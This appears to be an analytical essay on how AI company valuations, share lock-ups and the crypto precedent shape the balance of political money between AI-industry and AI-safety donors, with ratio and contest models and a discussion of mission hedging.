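This history covers one industry and one donor, and the donor was a criminal. If Bankman-Fried had been honest, he might have been giving again by 2024, when Bitcoin passed its old record. The history is therefore good evidence that an industry under threat can fund politics after a severe crash, but much weaker evidence that a safety donor could not do the same.

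### How AI differs from crypto

The safety side now has a corporate donor, Anthropic, which resembles Coinbase more than FTX because it has large revenues from real customers. It could keep giving to Public First after its shares had fallen, as long as customers kept paying and it still thought AI laws mattered to its business. Unlike Coinbase, however, it has so far forbidden the use of its money in elections, so it could only partly replace donors who had lost their wealth.

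Because Anthropic has thousands of shareholders, the safety side also doesn't depend on one person. If a co-founder committed a crime or changed his mind, the others could go on giving. But they all own the same stock, so a fall in its price would make them all poorer at once. Six people also gave most of the employees' known political money in 2026, so the safety side depends more on individual decisions than one would expect from the number of shareholders.

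Creditors are also unlikely to reclaim these donors' gifts. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But this applies only to money already given, not to pledges. Anthropic's co-founders and employees have pledged far more than the Future Fund did, and if a nonprofit hires staff on the strength of those pledges, an ordinary fall in the share price could leave it without money.

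Pledges from the crypto industry were unreliable too. In September 2025, a new committee called Fellowship PAC claimed commitments of $100 million. White found that its first filing listed no money. By November 11, 2026, it had spent $4.5 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026).

The AI industry is also better protected from a crash than crypto was. Meta's 2024 profit, which came almost entirely from advertising, was about 20 times Coinbase's 2023 revenue. Crypto companies rebuilt their fund without any supporter of that size. If AI shares fell as far as Bitcoin did, Meta could still pay for the industry's campaigns alone.

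Whether AI companies would want to spend on politics after a crash depends on its cause. FTX's failure made crypto look dangerous and encouraged regulators to act, so the industry had more reason to spend even though it had less money. An AI crash that followed a serious accident could have the same effect. If investors sold because models had stopped improving, legislators might lose interest in AI laws, and both the industry and AI safety donors would have less reason to spend.

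## What the cases share, and how the ratio moves in fast, slow and crash scenarios

In all seven cases, wealth limited how much donors could give to politics, but it did not determine how much they gave.

| Case | Source of wealth | Dependence on AI shares | Delay before use | Did giving rise with wealth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI stake | Between 33% and 99% of its money | Donors paid 9 to 14 months before the election | No, large gifts stopped after February 2026 |
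| OpenAI's president and staff | OpenAI shares and salaries | High for the Brockmans, unknown for the staff | Staff can sell mainly when OpenAI arranges it | The Brockmans stopped and a few employees started |
| Public First and Anthropic | Anthropic's cash, its employees and undisclosed donors | Unclear, because Anthropic pays from cash | Weeks | Partly: the total doubled in five months, but Anthropic's two gifts were equal |
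| Anthropic's listing | Anthropic shares | Almost complete | Up to a year, longer for charities | Pledges did, and it is too early to tell for political gifts |
| Musk, Meta and the largest technology companies | Cars, rockets, advertising and software | Low to moderate | None | Hardly |
| New York's 12th district | The two networks' funds | Same as for the networks | Public First spent most of its money in the last two weeks | Spending followed the contest, not wealth |
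| Crypto and FTX | Crypto exchanges and trading | None, but a similar dependence on crypto prices | About a year from FTX's failure to a new fund | No, companies gave about 12 times as much at the same Bitcoin price |

Most large gifts followed a specific event, such as the Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws, the attacks on Alex Bores or the lawsuit against Coinbase. Several donors stopped giving while getting richer, because their groups had enough cash or because the gifts had become embarrassing.

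The two sides differ most in how soon they can use their money. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Musk could spend theirs immediately. Most of the safety side's potential money is in Anthropic shares that the owners cannot yet sell or have promised to charity.

The seven cases are not independent, since Andreessen Horowitz appears in two of them and Anthropic in at least three. AI valuations also mostly rose during the period, so the cases are better evidence about a boom than about a crash. The closest precedent for a crash is crypto.

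### How the ratio depends on AI valuations

Let V be the level of AI company valuations, with V = 1 today. Each side has base money B, which does not depend on V, and AI-linked money kV, which does. The number k combines the share of the companies that the side's donors own, the fraction they can sell and their propensity to give. With I for industry and S for safety, the ratio is:

ratio = (B_I + k_I V) / (B_S + k_S V)

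If V rises, both sides get more money, and the side that gets the larger part of its money from AI shares grows faster. Calculus gives the exact condition. The slope of the ratio with respect to V is:

(k_I B_S − k_S B_I) / (B_S + k_S V)²

The denominator of this fraction is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. The ratio falls as V rises if k_S B_I > k_I B_S, or equivalently if k_S/B_S > k_I/B_I. The direction therefore depends on how large each side's AI-linked money is relative to its own base money, not on which side is richer or owns more AI shares.

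In an invented example, the industry side has $100 million of base money and $50 million of AI-linked money, while the safety side has $20 million of base money and $60 million of AI-linked money. The safety side has three dollars of AI-linked money for each dollar of base money, compared with fifty cents for the industry side, so the ratio of industry to safety money should fall in a boom and rise in a crash.

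| Scenario | V | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crash | 0.25 | $112.5 million | $35 million | 3.21 |
| Crash | 0.5 | $125 million | $50 million | 2.50 |
| Today | 1 | $150 million | $80 million | 1.88 |
| Slow progress | 1.1 | $155 million | $86 million | 1.80 |
| Fast progress | 2 | $200 million | $140 million | 1.43 |
| Fast progress for longer | 4 | $300 million | $260 million | 1.15 |

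The two sides' funds rise and fall together in every row, but the safety side's change by a larger percentage. When V doubles, the industry's money grows by a third and the safety side's by three-quarters. A crash about as deep as Bitcoin's in 2022 would leave the industry with more than three times as much money as the safety side.

The ratio would be at its highest, 5, if AI shares became worthless and only base money remained. However high V rose, the ratio could never fall below 50/60, or 0.83, because almost all the money on both sides would then be AI-linked. The two sides would have equal funds only if valuations rose eightfold.

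In the slow scenario, valuations hardly change the ratio, so other things matter more. Lock-ups end, donors have time to learn about politics, and groups can hire more staff. If a slow year let safety donors sell 50% more shares, their AI-linked money would rise from $66 million to $99 million and the ratio would fall from 1.80 to 1.30. Doubling V would change the ratio less than that.

### Whether the 2026 figures fit the example

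We cannot tell from the traceable gifts, $76 million to Leading the Future and $63 million to Public First, which network depends more on AI shares. Between 33% and 99% of the gifts to Leading the Future are linked to AI, depending on how Andreessen Horowitz earned its money. The AI-linked share of the gifts to Public First depends mainly on how one classifies the $40 million from Anthropic.

That money came from a company whose growth depends on AI, but which already has the cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before its listing. Some of that cash is committed, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, but a $40 million gift is only 0.03% of the $131 billion. A fall in the share price would not stop Anthropic from giving the same amount again. Its gifts have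 behaved like base money in a boom too, since it gave $20 million before its valuation grew 2.5-fold and another $20 million afterwards.

Anthropic's gifts and the roughly $3.4 million that its employees gave to Public First's super PACs make up 69% of the safety network's traceable money. If the company's gifts are AI-linked, that entire share is AI-linked. If they are base money, the known AI-linked share is only about 5%. The table covers both extremes, on the assumption that donors give a constant fraction of their AI wealth.

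| AI-linked part of industry money | AI-linked part of safety money | Ratio if V halves | Ratio today | Ratio if V doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 69% | 1.54 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 69% | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| 33% | 5% | 1.03 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| 99% | 5% | 0.63 | 1.21 | 2.29 |

Only the top row has the same pattern as the invented example. In the other rows, a boom favors the industry. The claim that AI progress shifts the balance of money toward safety is therefore a forecast about later elections, not a finding about the 2026 elections, and it depends on two changes.

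One change is to count the $40 million that Meta left in its super PACs on the industry side. Most of that is base money, so the AI-linked share of the industry's money drops to between 22% and 65%. Even at 65%, the ratio then falls as V rises, provided that Anthropic's gifts count as AI-linked.

The other change is that Anthropic's employees are becoming able to sell their shares. If they give at their past rate, sales of $50 billion would lead to $44 million in gifts. Adding that to a repeat of Public First's 2026 funds would make 44% of the safety side's money AI-linked if Anthropic's own gifts count as base money, and 82% if they do not. A boom would then probably favor the safety side, although the industry side could still gain more if it did not include Meta and Andreessen Horowitz's gifts depended entirely on AI.

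The formula also assumes that a donor whose AI wealth doubles gives twice as much, and the cases contradict this. Musk's election spending, for example, hardly rose while his fortune roughly quadrupled. If AI-linked giving on both sides grew with the square root of V, a doubling of wealth would raise it by only 41%. AI valuations would then move the ratio in the same direction, but by less. In the invented example, the ratio would fall from 1.88 to 1.63 rather than 1.43 when V doubles, and rise to 2.17 rather than 2.50 when V halves.

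### If higher stakes make the industry give more

A boom may also change how much donors want to give. As AI companies become more valuable, a strict law can cost their owners more, so they have more reason to spend against it. Suppose a doubling of V also doubles the industry side's propensity to give, from both AI and other wealth. In the example, the industry side's money would then be $400 million instead of $200 million. The ratio would be 400/140, or 2.86, so a boom would help the industry after all.

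Much smaller changes are enough to reverse the result. If V doubles, a 31% rise in the industry's propensity to give keeps the ratio at 1.88. If both sides' propensities double as well, the increases cancel out and the ratio returns to 1.43. The outcome depends on which side's propensity grows more, and small differences in propensity can outweigh large changes in wealth.

Nvidia's case supports the assumption most clearly, because its lobbying budget grew far faster than its share price while it was fighting a ban on chip sales to China. The crypto companies' donations and Meta's state super PACs also followed threats from regulators or legislators.

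The behavior of Leading the Future's donors weakens the assumption that donors give more when the stakes rise. The stakes had risen because OpenAI was worth more and New York had passed an AI safety law, yet Greg Brockman canceled his second gift. Meta also took back some of its money. A regression on these donors would find that higher stakes reduced giving, but there are too few of them to establish a general rule.

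The two groups of cases are compatible if donors respond to a threat that money can remove. Nvidia wanted one decision from a friendly administration, and its lobbyists could work out of public view. Leading the Future had to win over voters who increasingly disliked its donors, so a second $25 million might achieve little, or even help the other side raise money.

The same reasoning makes an increase in industry giving more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan, and elected a Democratic Congress that may write stricter rules. A specific bill would give companies a concrete reason to spend. They may prefer lobbyists and nonprofits to election advertisements, so even a large increase might not appear in super PAC filings.

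The safety side's willingness would probably rise too, as it did after the attacks on Bores. The 2.86 calculation, in which the industry's propensity doubles and the safety side does not respond, is therefore a pessimistic case for safety donors. It still shows why a rise in Anthropic's share price should not be treated as an automatic gain for them.

### Anthropic's value against the rest of the industry

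Most of the safety side's AI wealth is in Anthropic, while the industry side's is spread over OpenAI, venture capital funds and large technology companies. Because the values of these companies may not move together, the formula needs two valuation levels instead of a single V, one for Anthropic and one for the other companies. The results below use the same starting sums as before and tie all safety money to Anthropic and all industry money to the other companies.

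| Change in values | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles, others do not change | $150 million | $140 million | 1.07 |
| All double | $200 million | $140 million | 1.43 |
| Others double, Anthropic does not change | $200 million | $80 million | 2.50 |
| Others double, Anthropic halves | $200 million | $50 million | 4.00 |

AI progress is fast in all four rows, yet the ratio varies almost fourfold. To forecast the ratio, a safety donor who expects fast progress also needs to predict whether Anthropic or one of its competitors will earn the profits.

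Anthropic was clearly ahead from March 2025 to the end of 2026, but its lead was less steady than the growth in its value suggests. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered weak by its standards. He wrote that it had struggled against OpenAI that quarter because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. By early December, OpenAI's revenue was flat and Anthropic's shares were far above their offer price, so the competitive position had changed twice in about half a year.

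Anthropic also faces an unusual political risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety. Companies must list every serious risk they can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute with the company. A government that dislikes the safety side's politics could reduce that side's funds by acting against one company, but it has no comparably simple way to reduce the industry side's funds.

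The two sides' wealth partly overlaps, because Amazon, Alphabet and many venture capital investors also own Anthropic shares. When Anthropic's value rises, some donors who want light regulation get richer as well, so the ratio of 1.07 in the table is too favorable to the safety side. The error is larger if those investors spend their gains on AI politics, but so far their lobbying budgets have hardly changed.

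Safety donors can reduce the risk by selling some Anthropic shares and holding cash or other investments. If they turn half of the $60 million in the invented example into base money, they have $50 million of base money and $30 million of AI-linked money. The ratio then rises only to 1.92 if V halves and falls only to 1.82 if V doubles. This protects them against a crash, but they give up most of the gain from a boom.

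The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who kept theirs. One company's fall does not predict another's, and anyone who sold Anthropic at $88 in November missed a rise to about $120 within two weeks. But a donor who wants to fund a campaign on a fixed date needs a reliable sum more than the highest possible one.

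Anthropic's co-founders are unusually free to sell their stock. Founders often keep theirs because selling it would mean losing control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Its votes do not depend on how much ordinary stock the co-founders own, so they could sell ordinary shares to raise political money without giving up that majority. They do not vote on most of the board's directors, whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses.

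### Lock-ups, elections and very fast progress

Rising valuations help the safety side only if its donors can use the money before governments make the important decisions. Many Anthropic shares can be sold before the two main lock-ups end in May and November 2027. Employees, former employees and other insiders except the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price.

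That was a tenth of what the group owns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the group could sell at most 10% of its locked-up securities, which implies a total of more than 3 billion shares and rights to shares. If insiders sold everything they were allowed to on the first day and gave the same 0.09% to politics as in earlier sales, they would give about $23 million. No public record yet shows how many insiders sold.

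More shares are released in December, January and February, and another 1.7 billion become available after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. These later totals include outside investors' shares, so only part of the money can reach safety donors. MarketWatch argued that the extra supply could push the price down for a year. That would hurt safety donors especially, because they would all be selling the same stock in the same months. But the schedule is public, so buyers should already have lowered what they are willing to pay.

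Forecasts of very fast progress leave little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

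| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic lists, and insiders other than founders may sell up to 315 million shares |
| December 15, 2026, to February 2, 2027 | Shareholders may sell up to 1.3 billion more shares, in four steps |
| February 2027 | Middle estimate of the group's fastest model for a superhuman AI researcher |
| May 17, 2027 | Latest end of the general lock-up |
| July to December 2027 | Most of the group's simpler estimates |
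| November 18, 2027 | Latest end of the co-founders' lock-up |
| Mid-2028 | Latest of the group's simpler estimates |
| November 7, 2028 | Federal elections |
| January 2029 | The new Congress and president take office |

Every estimated date in the table falls before the 2028 elections, and most fall before the co-founders can sell all their shares. If the estimates are right, officials already in office will deal with the first such systems. Safety donors who become rich in 2027 could not help elect replacements in time.

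The forecasts are very uncertain, and one new measurement can move them by more than a year in either direction. In August 2026 the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected it in 2027, mainly because the testing organization METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Under the group's own model, the acceleration the group inferred from that estimate had less than a 4% chance of happening, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as the old dates.

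In such a fast scenario, the ratio of money that donors can use early matters more than the ratio of their eventual funds, because a boom can make safety donors much richer without giving them much influence in time. In the invented example, suppose that valuations double, the industry can use all its money, and the safety side can use its base money but only a quarter of its AI-linked money before the decisions. The safety side then has $50 million to use instead of $140 million, and the ratio is 4.00 instead of 1.43.

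Spending would also shift toward lobbying, research and advertisements about bills, which groups use to influence officials between elections. The six large companies other than Anthropic spent about 16 times as much on federal lobbying as Anthropic did in 2025 and the first half of 2026, although much of that lobbying concerned other subjects. But Anthropic's ban on using its gifts in elections would matter less, because Public First Action could spend them on lobbying and public education in 2027.

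The safety side also has some ways around the lock-up. Dustin Moskovitz could pay for campaigns early from his older fortune and let Anthropic's employees take over other work later. Anthropic can pay from cash. It is setting up an in-house team to advise presidential candidates of both parties and run its political funding program (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, thought the effort was meant to shape or prevent regulation, so some of its money may not belong on the safety side.

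If progress is less extreme, Anthropic's donors may benefit from selling earlier than OpenAI's. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027. If it listed in the middle of that year with an ordinary 180-day lock-up, many of its shareholders could not sell freely until about the beginning of 2028, most of a year after Anthropic's employees. However, Leading the Future's current donors can give without OpenAI's listing, so the later listing would mainly delay giving by new industry donors and by the OpenAI employees who support safeguards.

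### Laws, taxes and pauses that lower share values

If the safety side wins strict laws, it may reduce the value of the shares that fund it. Investors showed that they take this possibility seriously on November 5, 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 5% and companies lost over $2 trillion in value. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the selloff to fears that a Democratic Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centers. Makers of chips and other data center equipment had the worst losses, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

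A fall of this size would hardly affect political funds. If V drops by 5% in the invented example, the ratio rises from 1.88 to 1.92. Anthropic also went public two weeks later at a price above the $70 to $78 a share it had proposed on November 10, so fear of regulation had evidently not put off buyers of the stock that matters most to safety donors.

Investors also did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. On November 30, the company announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior fits human values and intentions). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei also called for laws that could block powerful models from being trained or released without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to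 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

This is a limited counterexample to the idea that any pause lowers share values. Six weeks is short, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the new model was very powerful. They may also have thought the laws were unlikely to pass. A long halt across the whole industry would be different, because AI valuations depend on profits from models that do not exist yet. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's listing documents as saying that its main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which some supporters of a halt want to ban. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

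A law's effect on the ratio depends on which companies it hurts. A rule requiring all developers to test their most powerful models might cost Anthropic less than its competitors, because Anthropic already does such tests. Its value could then hold up better than theirs, and the ratio would fall. A law that capped the size of models, or limited the computing power companies could buy, would hurt Anthropic at least as much as OpenAI but leave Meta's advertising profits mostly intact, so the ratio would rise.

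Taxes on share sales would also affect the safety side more if its money is more AI-linked. If the combined top rate in California rose from 37% to 50%, an owner who sold shares that had cost almost nothing would keep about 21% less. In the invented example, reducing the AI-linked money by that much would lower the industry's total by 7% and the safety side's by 15%, and raise the ratio from 1.88 to 2.07. Owners could avoid the tax by giving shares directly to a 501(c)(4), so the real effect would be smaller.

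A safety donor may accept such losses, since the money is meant to get the law passed. But opponents can try for years to repeal a law or weaken its enforcement, as Leading the Future's support for a milder version of New York's RAISE Act suggests. If a strict law halved AI valuations in the invented example, the safety side would have $50 million to defend it against the industry's $125 million. If its donors had converted half of their AI-linked holdings to cash before the fall, they would have $65 million.

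## What the ratio does to the value of another safety dollar

The ratio of industry to safety money does not show how much difference another $1 million from a safety donor would make. In the invented example, a doubling of AI valuations lowers the ratio from 1.88 to 1.43, which helps the safety side as a whole. But the doubling also cuts the effect of another $1 million by almost 40%, because the two sides' combined funds are much larger.

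### Influence as a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980, in an essay later reprinted as *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 2001). *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) restates it as a game in which two players bid for a political favor. A higher bid improves a player's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. In the simplest version, a player's chance equals their share of all the money bid. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains this with the example of two people buying raffle tickets.

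Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies the same formula to two parties that advertise before an election. He also applies it to lobbying, where the share stands for how close the final policy comes to what one side wants. With S for safety money and I for industry money, the safety side's share of influence is:

share = S / (S + I)

The effect of one more safety dollar is the slope of this share with respect to S:

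((S + I) − S) / (S + I)² = I / (S + I)²

With $80 million on the safety side and $150 million on the industry side, this comes to 150/230², or about 0.0028. Another $1 million therefore adds 0.28 percentage points to the safety side's share.

| AI valuations | Safety side | Industry side | Safety share of influence | Added by another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | $50 million | $125 million | 28.6% | 0.41 points |
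| Stay the same | $80 million | $150 million | 34.8% | 0.28 points |
| Double | $140 million | $200 million | 41.2% | 0.17 points |

The slope also equals the industry's share of influence divided by the total money in the contest. In the boom, the industry's share falls by a tenth, from 65% to 59%, while the total grows by almost half, from $230 million to $340 million. Most of the drop in the value of a safety dollar therefore comes from the larger total rather than the better ratio. If both funds doubled, to $160 million and $300 million, the safety share would stay at 34.8%, and another $1 million would add 0.14 points, half as much as before the doubling.

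More industry money does not necessarily make a safety dollar more valuable either. If the industry side had $200 million and the safety side still had $80 million, another $1 million for safety would add 0.26 points, slightly less than when the industry had $150 million. In this model, a rival's money raises the value of one's own next dollar only while the rival has less money. The size of Leading the Future's fund is therefore not a good reason for a safety donor to give more when it grows, though there may be other good reasons.

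The value of another safety dollar is the share of influence it adds multiplied by how much each percentage point matters. Each point may matter much more when AI advances quickly, since governments would be deciding about more dangerous systems. If the increase is large enough, a donor should want to have more money in a boom, even though each dollar then buys less influence.

### Mission hedging

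Roth Tran (2017) named mission hedging and gave the first formal model of it in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. In her model, a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking, first invests its endowment. An event then changes both the level of the activity and share prices, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing the activity. If people smoke more, tobacco companies earn more, so a foundation that holds tobacco shares has more money when there are more smokers to help.

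This is useful only if an extra dollar does more good when the harmful activity is at a higher level. Roth Tran describes two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last part of its habitat, or the foundation's work may reduce the activity by a fixed proportion. For instance, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million, at the same cost.

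For a foundation that starts with an endowment of 1 and moves a little money from asset *k* to asset *j*, she derives this gain in expected benefit per unit moved:

gain = Cov(U, r_j − r_k) + E[U] × E[r_j − r_k]

U is the benefit of one more dollar, and r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets. The covariance is positive if asset *j* does better than asset *k* when money is most useful. The second term is the difference in average returns, multiplied by the average benefit of a dollar. So a foundation can gain from holding an asset with a lower average return if that asset pays out when money is most useful.

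In *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, Hillebrandt (2018) extended the idea to other kinds of donors and other harms, including dangerous new technology. His example is a $1 million climate endowment that earns $50,000 in an ordinary portfolio whatever happens. In fossil fuel shares, it earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if warming is severe. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the shares earn $35,000 on average. But he assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe, so the fossil fuel shares pay for 3,050 years on average and the ordinary portfolio for 2,750.

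The example assumes that money is ten times as useful in the worse world, but for some causes it may be more useful in the better one. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* calls an investment "leveraging" if it is meant to pay out in better worlds because money does more good there. This could apply to AI safety if fast AI progress left legislators unable to react. Political money might then do more good in a world with slow progress, in which case a donor should hold fewer AI shares. Hillebrandt mentions a similar problem with climate change, where severe warming may eventually leave little for a donor to prevent.

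Both authors also address the objection that buying shares in a harmful company helps it. Roth Tran's basic model assumes that it does not. She cites a study of polluting companies in which environmentally minded investors had to hold at least 20% of all investment in a company before it would choose cleaner technology. That is some reassurance for a donor who buys listed shares from another investor. Hillebrandt warns that seed money for a start-up is different, because the company might not exist without it.

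Safety donors' first investments in Anthropic were closer to seed money, since more than 20 venture capital firms had turned the company down. Those investments did harm if Anthropic has mainly made AI development faster rather than safer, and people on the safety side still disagree about whether it has. Keeping the shares in 2026 is easier to defend, because selling them on the stock market would not take money out of the company.

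Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations." A university with broad aims has no particular reason to own oil shares as a hedge. Nor does a donor who might switch from AI safety to another cause, such as malaria nets, have a particular reason to hedge this way, since money that arrives mainly in an AI boom is poorly suited to funding that cause.

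### When AI shares are better than cash

The contest model makes it possible to calculate how much more important influence must be in a boom to justify holding AI shares. Suppose that an AI share costs $1 and that there are only two outcomes. In the fast scenario it rises to $2, and in the slow scenario it falls to 50 cents. Ignoring interest, the share is fairly priced if its average future value is also $1. If *q* is the probability of the fast scenario, then:

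2q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1, so q = 1/3

Compared with a donor who keeps $1 in cash, the owner of the share has $1 more with a probability of one third and 50 cents less with a probability of two thirds. Each dollar then buys influence at the rates in the table above. Let W_fast and W_slow be the importance of a percentage point of influence in the two scenarios. Holding the share is better than holding cash if:

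1/3 × $1 × 0.173 × W_fast > 2/3 × $0.50 × 0.408 × W_slow

The probabilities and dollar amounts multiply to one third on both sides and cancel out, which leaves:

W_fast / W_slow > 0.408 / 0.173 = 2.36

Cash is therefore better unless influence matters more than 2.36 times as much in the fast scenario as in the slow one. If it matters only twice as much, the donor is right that fast progress makes politics more important, but cash is still better.

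The required factor also depends on the share price. If the donor has good reason to think that the fast scenario has a 40% probability and that the market is wrong, the factor falls to 1.77. But part of the case for the shares is then that they are underpriced, which would appeal equally to an investor with no interest in AI safety.

*A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* points out that Roth Tran's result supports investing extra in the objectionable company but does not show how much. The contest model gives a partial answer. The first AI shares safety donors hold are the easiest to justify, because each additional share makes the safety side richer in booms and poorer in crashes. The next table keeps the safety side's total at $80 million today and varies how much of it rises and falls with AI valuations.

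| AI-linked part of the safety side's $80 million | Factor by which influence must matter more in the fast scenario |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| $30 million | 1.66 |
| $60 million (the invented example) | 2.36 |
| All $80 million | 2.98 |

If influence mattered twice as much in the fast scenario, the best amount would be about $46 million, but the safety side in the example already has $60 million. One more donor should then hold cash, but should buy AI shares if the rest of the safety side held none. The choice depends on what the other donors own, and Anthropic's employees and co-founders own a lot of Anthropic stock. The EA Forum page *Mission-correlated investing* lists a variant in which altruists choose investments that do not rise and fall with those of other altruists.

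This gives AI safety donors a reason to hold shares in other AI companies rather than Anthropic. In the invented example, if the other companies double in value and Anthropic halves, the industry side has $200 million and the safety side has $50 million, and another $1 million for safety adds 0.32 points. If Anthropic doubles and the others do not change, it adds only 0.18 points. A donor with shares in Anthropic's competitors would have extra money when the rest of the safety side was short of it. The donor would also have to explain why a safety campaign was funded by the profits of companies it criticized.

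All these figures are based on the assumption that share prices show how fast AI is advancing. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimated that a simple portfolio of AI-related investments would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, so its returns would account for at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in progress. The post concluded that hedging looked worse than a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money under most of the assumptions it tested. A carefully chosen portfolio might follow progress more closely, but the post didn't estimate how much more closely.

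The case for holding the shares can weaken a lot even if AI capability and share prices are fairly closely connected. Suppose influence matters five times as much when capability rises quickly as when it does not. Suppose also that capability rises quickly in 80% of the cases where share prices double and in 20% of those where they halve. The average importance of influence is 4.2 when prices double (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) and 1.8 when they halve (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). The ratio between these averages is 2.33 rather than five, which is just too low to justify the shares. The cases where capability rises quickly but prices halve also include the outcome a safety donor should fear most, in which dangerous systems arrive during a stock market crash and the money to respond to them has gone.

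### Where the contest model may be wrong

Political money may have increasing or decreasing returns, which the simple formula ignores. Tullock's general version raises each side's money to a power, R, before calculating its share of influence. Baye and colleagues describe an R below 1 as decreasing returns and an R above 1 as increasing returns. With an R of 0.5, the factor needed to justify holding AI stock rises from 2.36 to 2.68. With an R of 2, it falls to 1.51. A donor who thinks the richer side has a more than proportional advantage has a stronger reason to hold AI stock. At any R, doubling both funds still leaves each side's share of influence the same and halves the value of another dollar.

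A sharp spending threshold could favor either cash or AI shares. If the safety side needs $60 million to run a national campaign, a fall to $50 million would rule that out, so cash that prevents the fall is worth far more than the formula implies. If it needs $130 million, it can reach that sum only in a boom, so AI shares look better. There may also be a limit to how much a side can usefully spend. If that limit were $100 million, another dollar would add nothing when valuations double, and cash would be the better choice however important AI policy had become. Leading the Future finished the 2026 campaign with about $20 million unspent, which suggests that election spending has such a limit. Lobbying and policy research could probably absorb more, though more slowly.

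Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a more fundamental change. He let success depend on the difference between the two sides' spending:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(I − S)))

The number k sets how much the gap matters. In the invented example, the gap is $60 million if valuations double and $75 million if they halve. If k is 0.02 per $1 million, another $1 million from safety donors adds 0.36 points in the first case and 0.30 in the second. This order is the reverse of the one in Tullock's model. AI shares would then be better than cash as long as influence mattered more than 0.84 times as much in the fast scenario as in the slow one.

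Hirshleifer defended his version by arguing that a side that spends nothing need not lose everything. American AI politics supports this, because the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws months before Public First existed. But his formula treats a $60 million gap the same whether the funds are $0 and $60 million or $1 billion and $1.06 billion. That is hard to believe of advertising, where the two larger campaigns would look nearly equal to voters. The ratio version seems more plausible when both sides are spending heavily, as they were in 2026. Still, the 2.36 is reliable only if the formula behind it is right, and nobody has tested either formula on AI campaigns.

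Dollars may also differ in their effect. A reader of Transformer compared the $880,000 of hard money from Anthropic employees with $25 million of super PAC spending and doubted that the smaller sum could compete. For the two sums to have an equal effect, each hard dollar would need about 28 times the effect of a super PAC dollar. Public distrust of the AI industry could also make the industry's dollars less effective. If each safety dollar counted as two industry dollars, the safety share in the example would be 52% instead of 35%. Another $1 million would add 0.31 percentage points, only slightly more than the original 0.28, because the safety side's existing money would also count double.

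The contest model does not apply where the two sides want the same thing, because their money then adds together. Both networks ran advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, and both could support a federal law that required some transparency from AI developers. A safety dollar spent on such a law might be wasted because the law would pass anyway, or it might be unusually effective because the only obstacle is that legislators are busy with other subjects. A donor has to look at the particular bill to find out which.

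### Giving now or later

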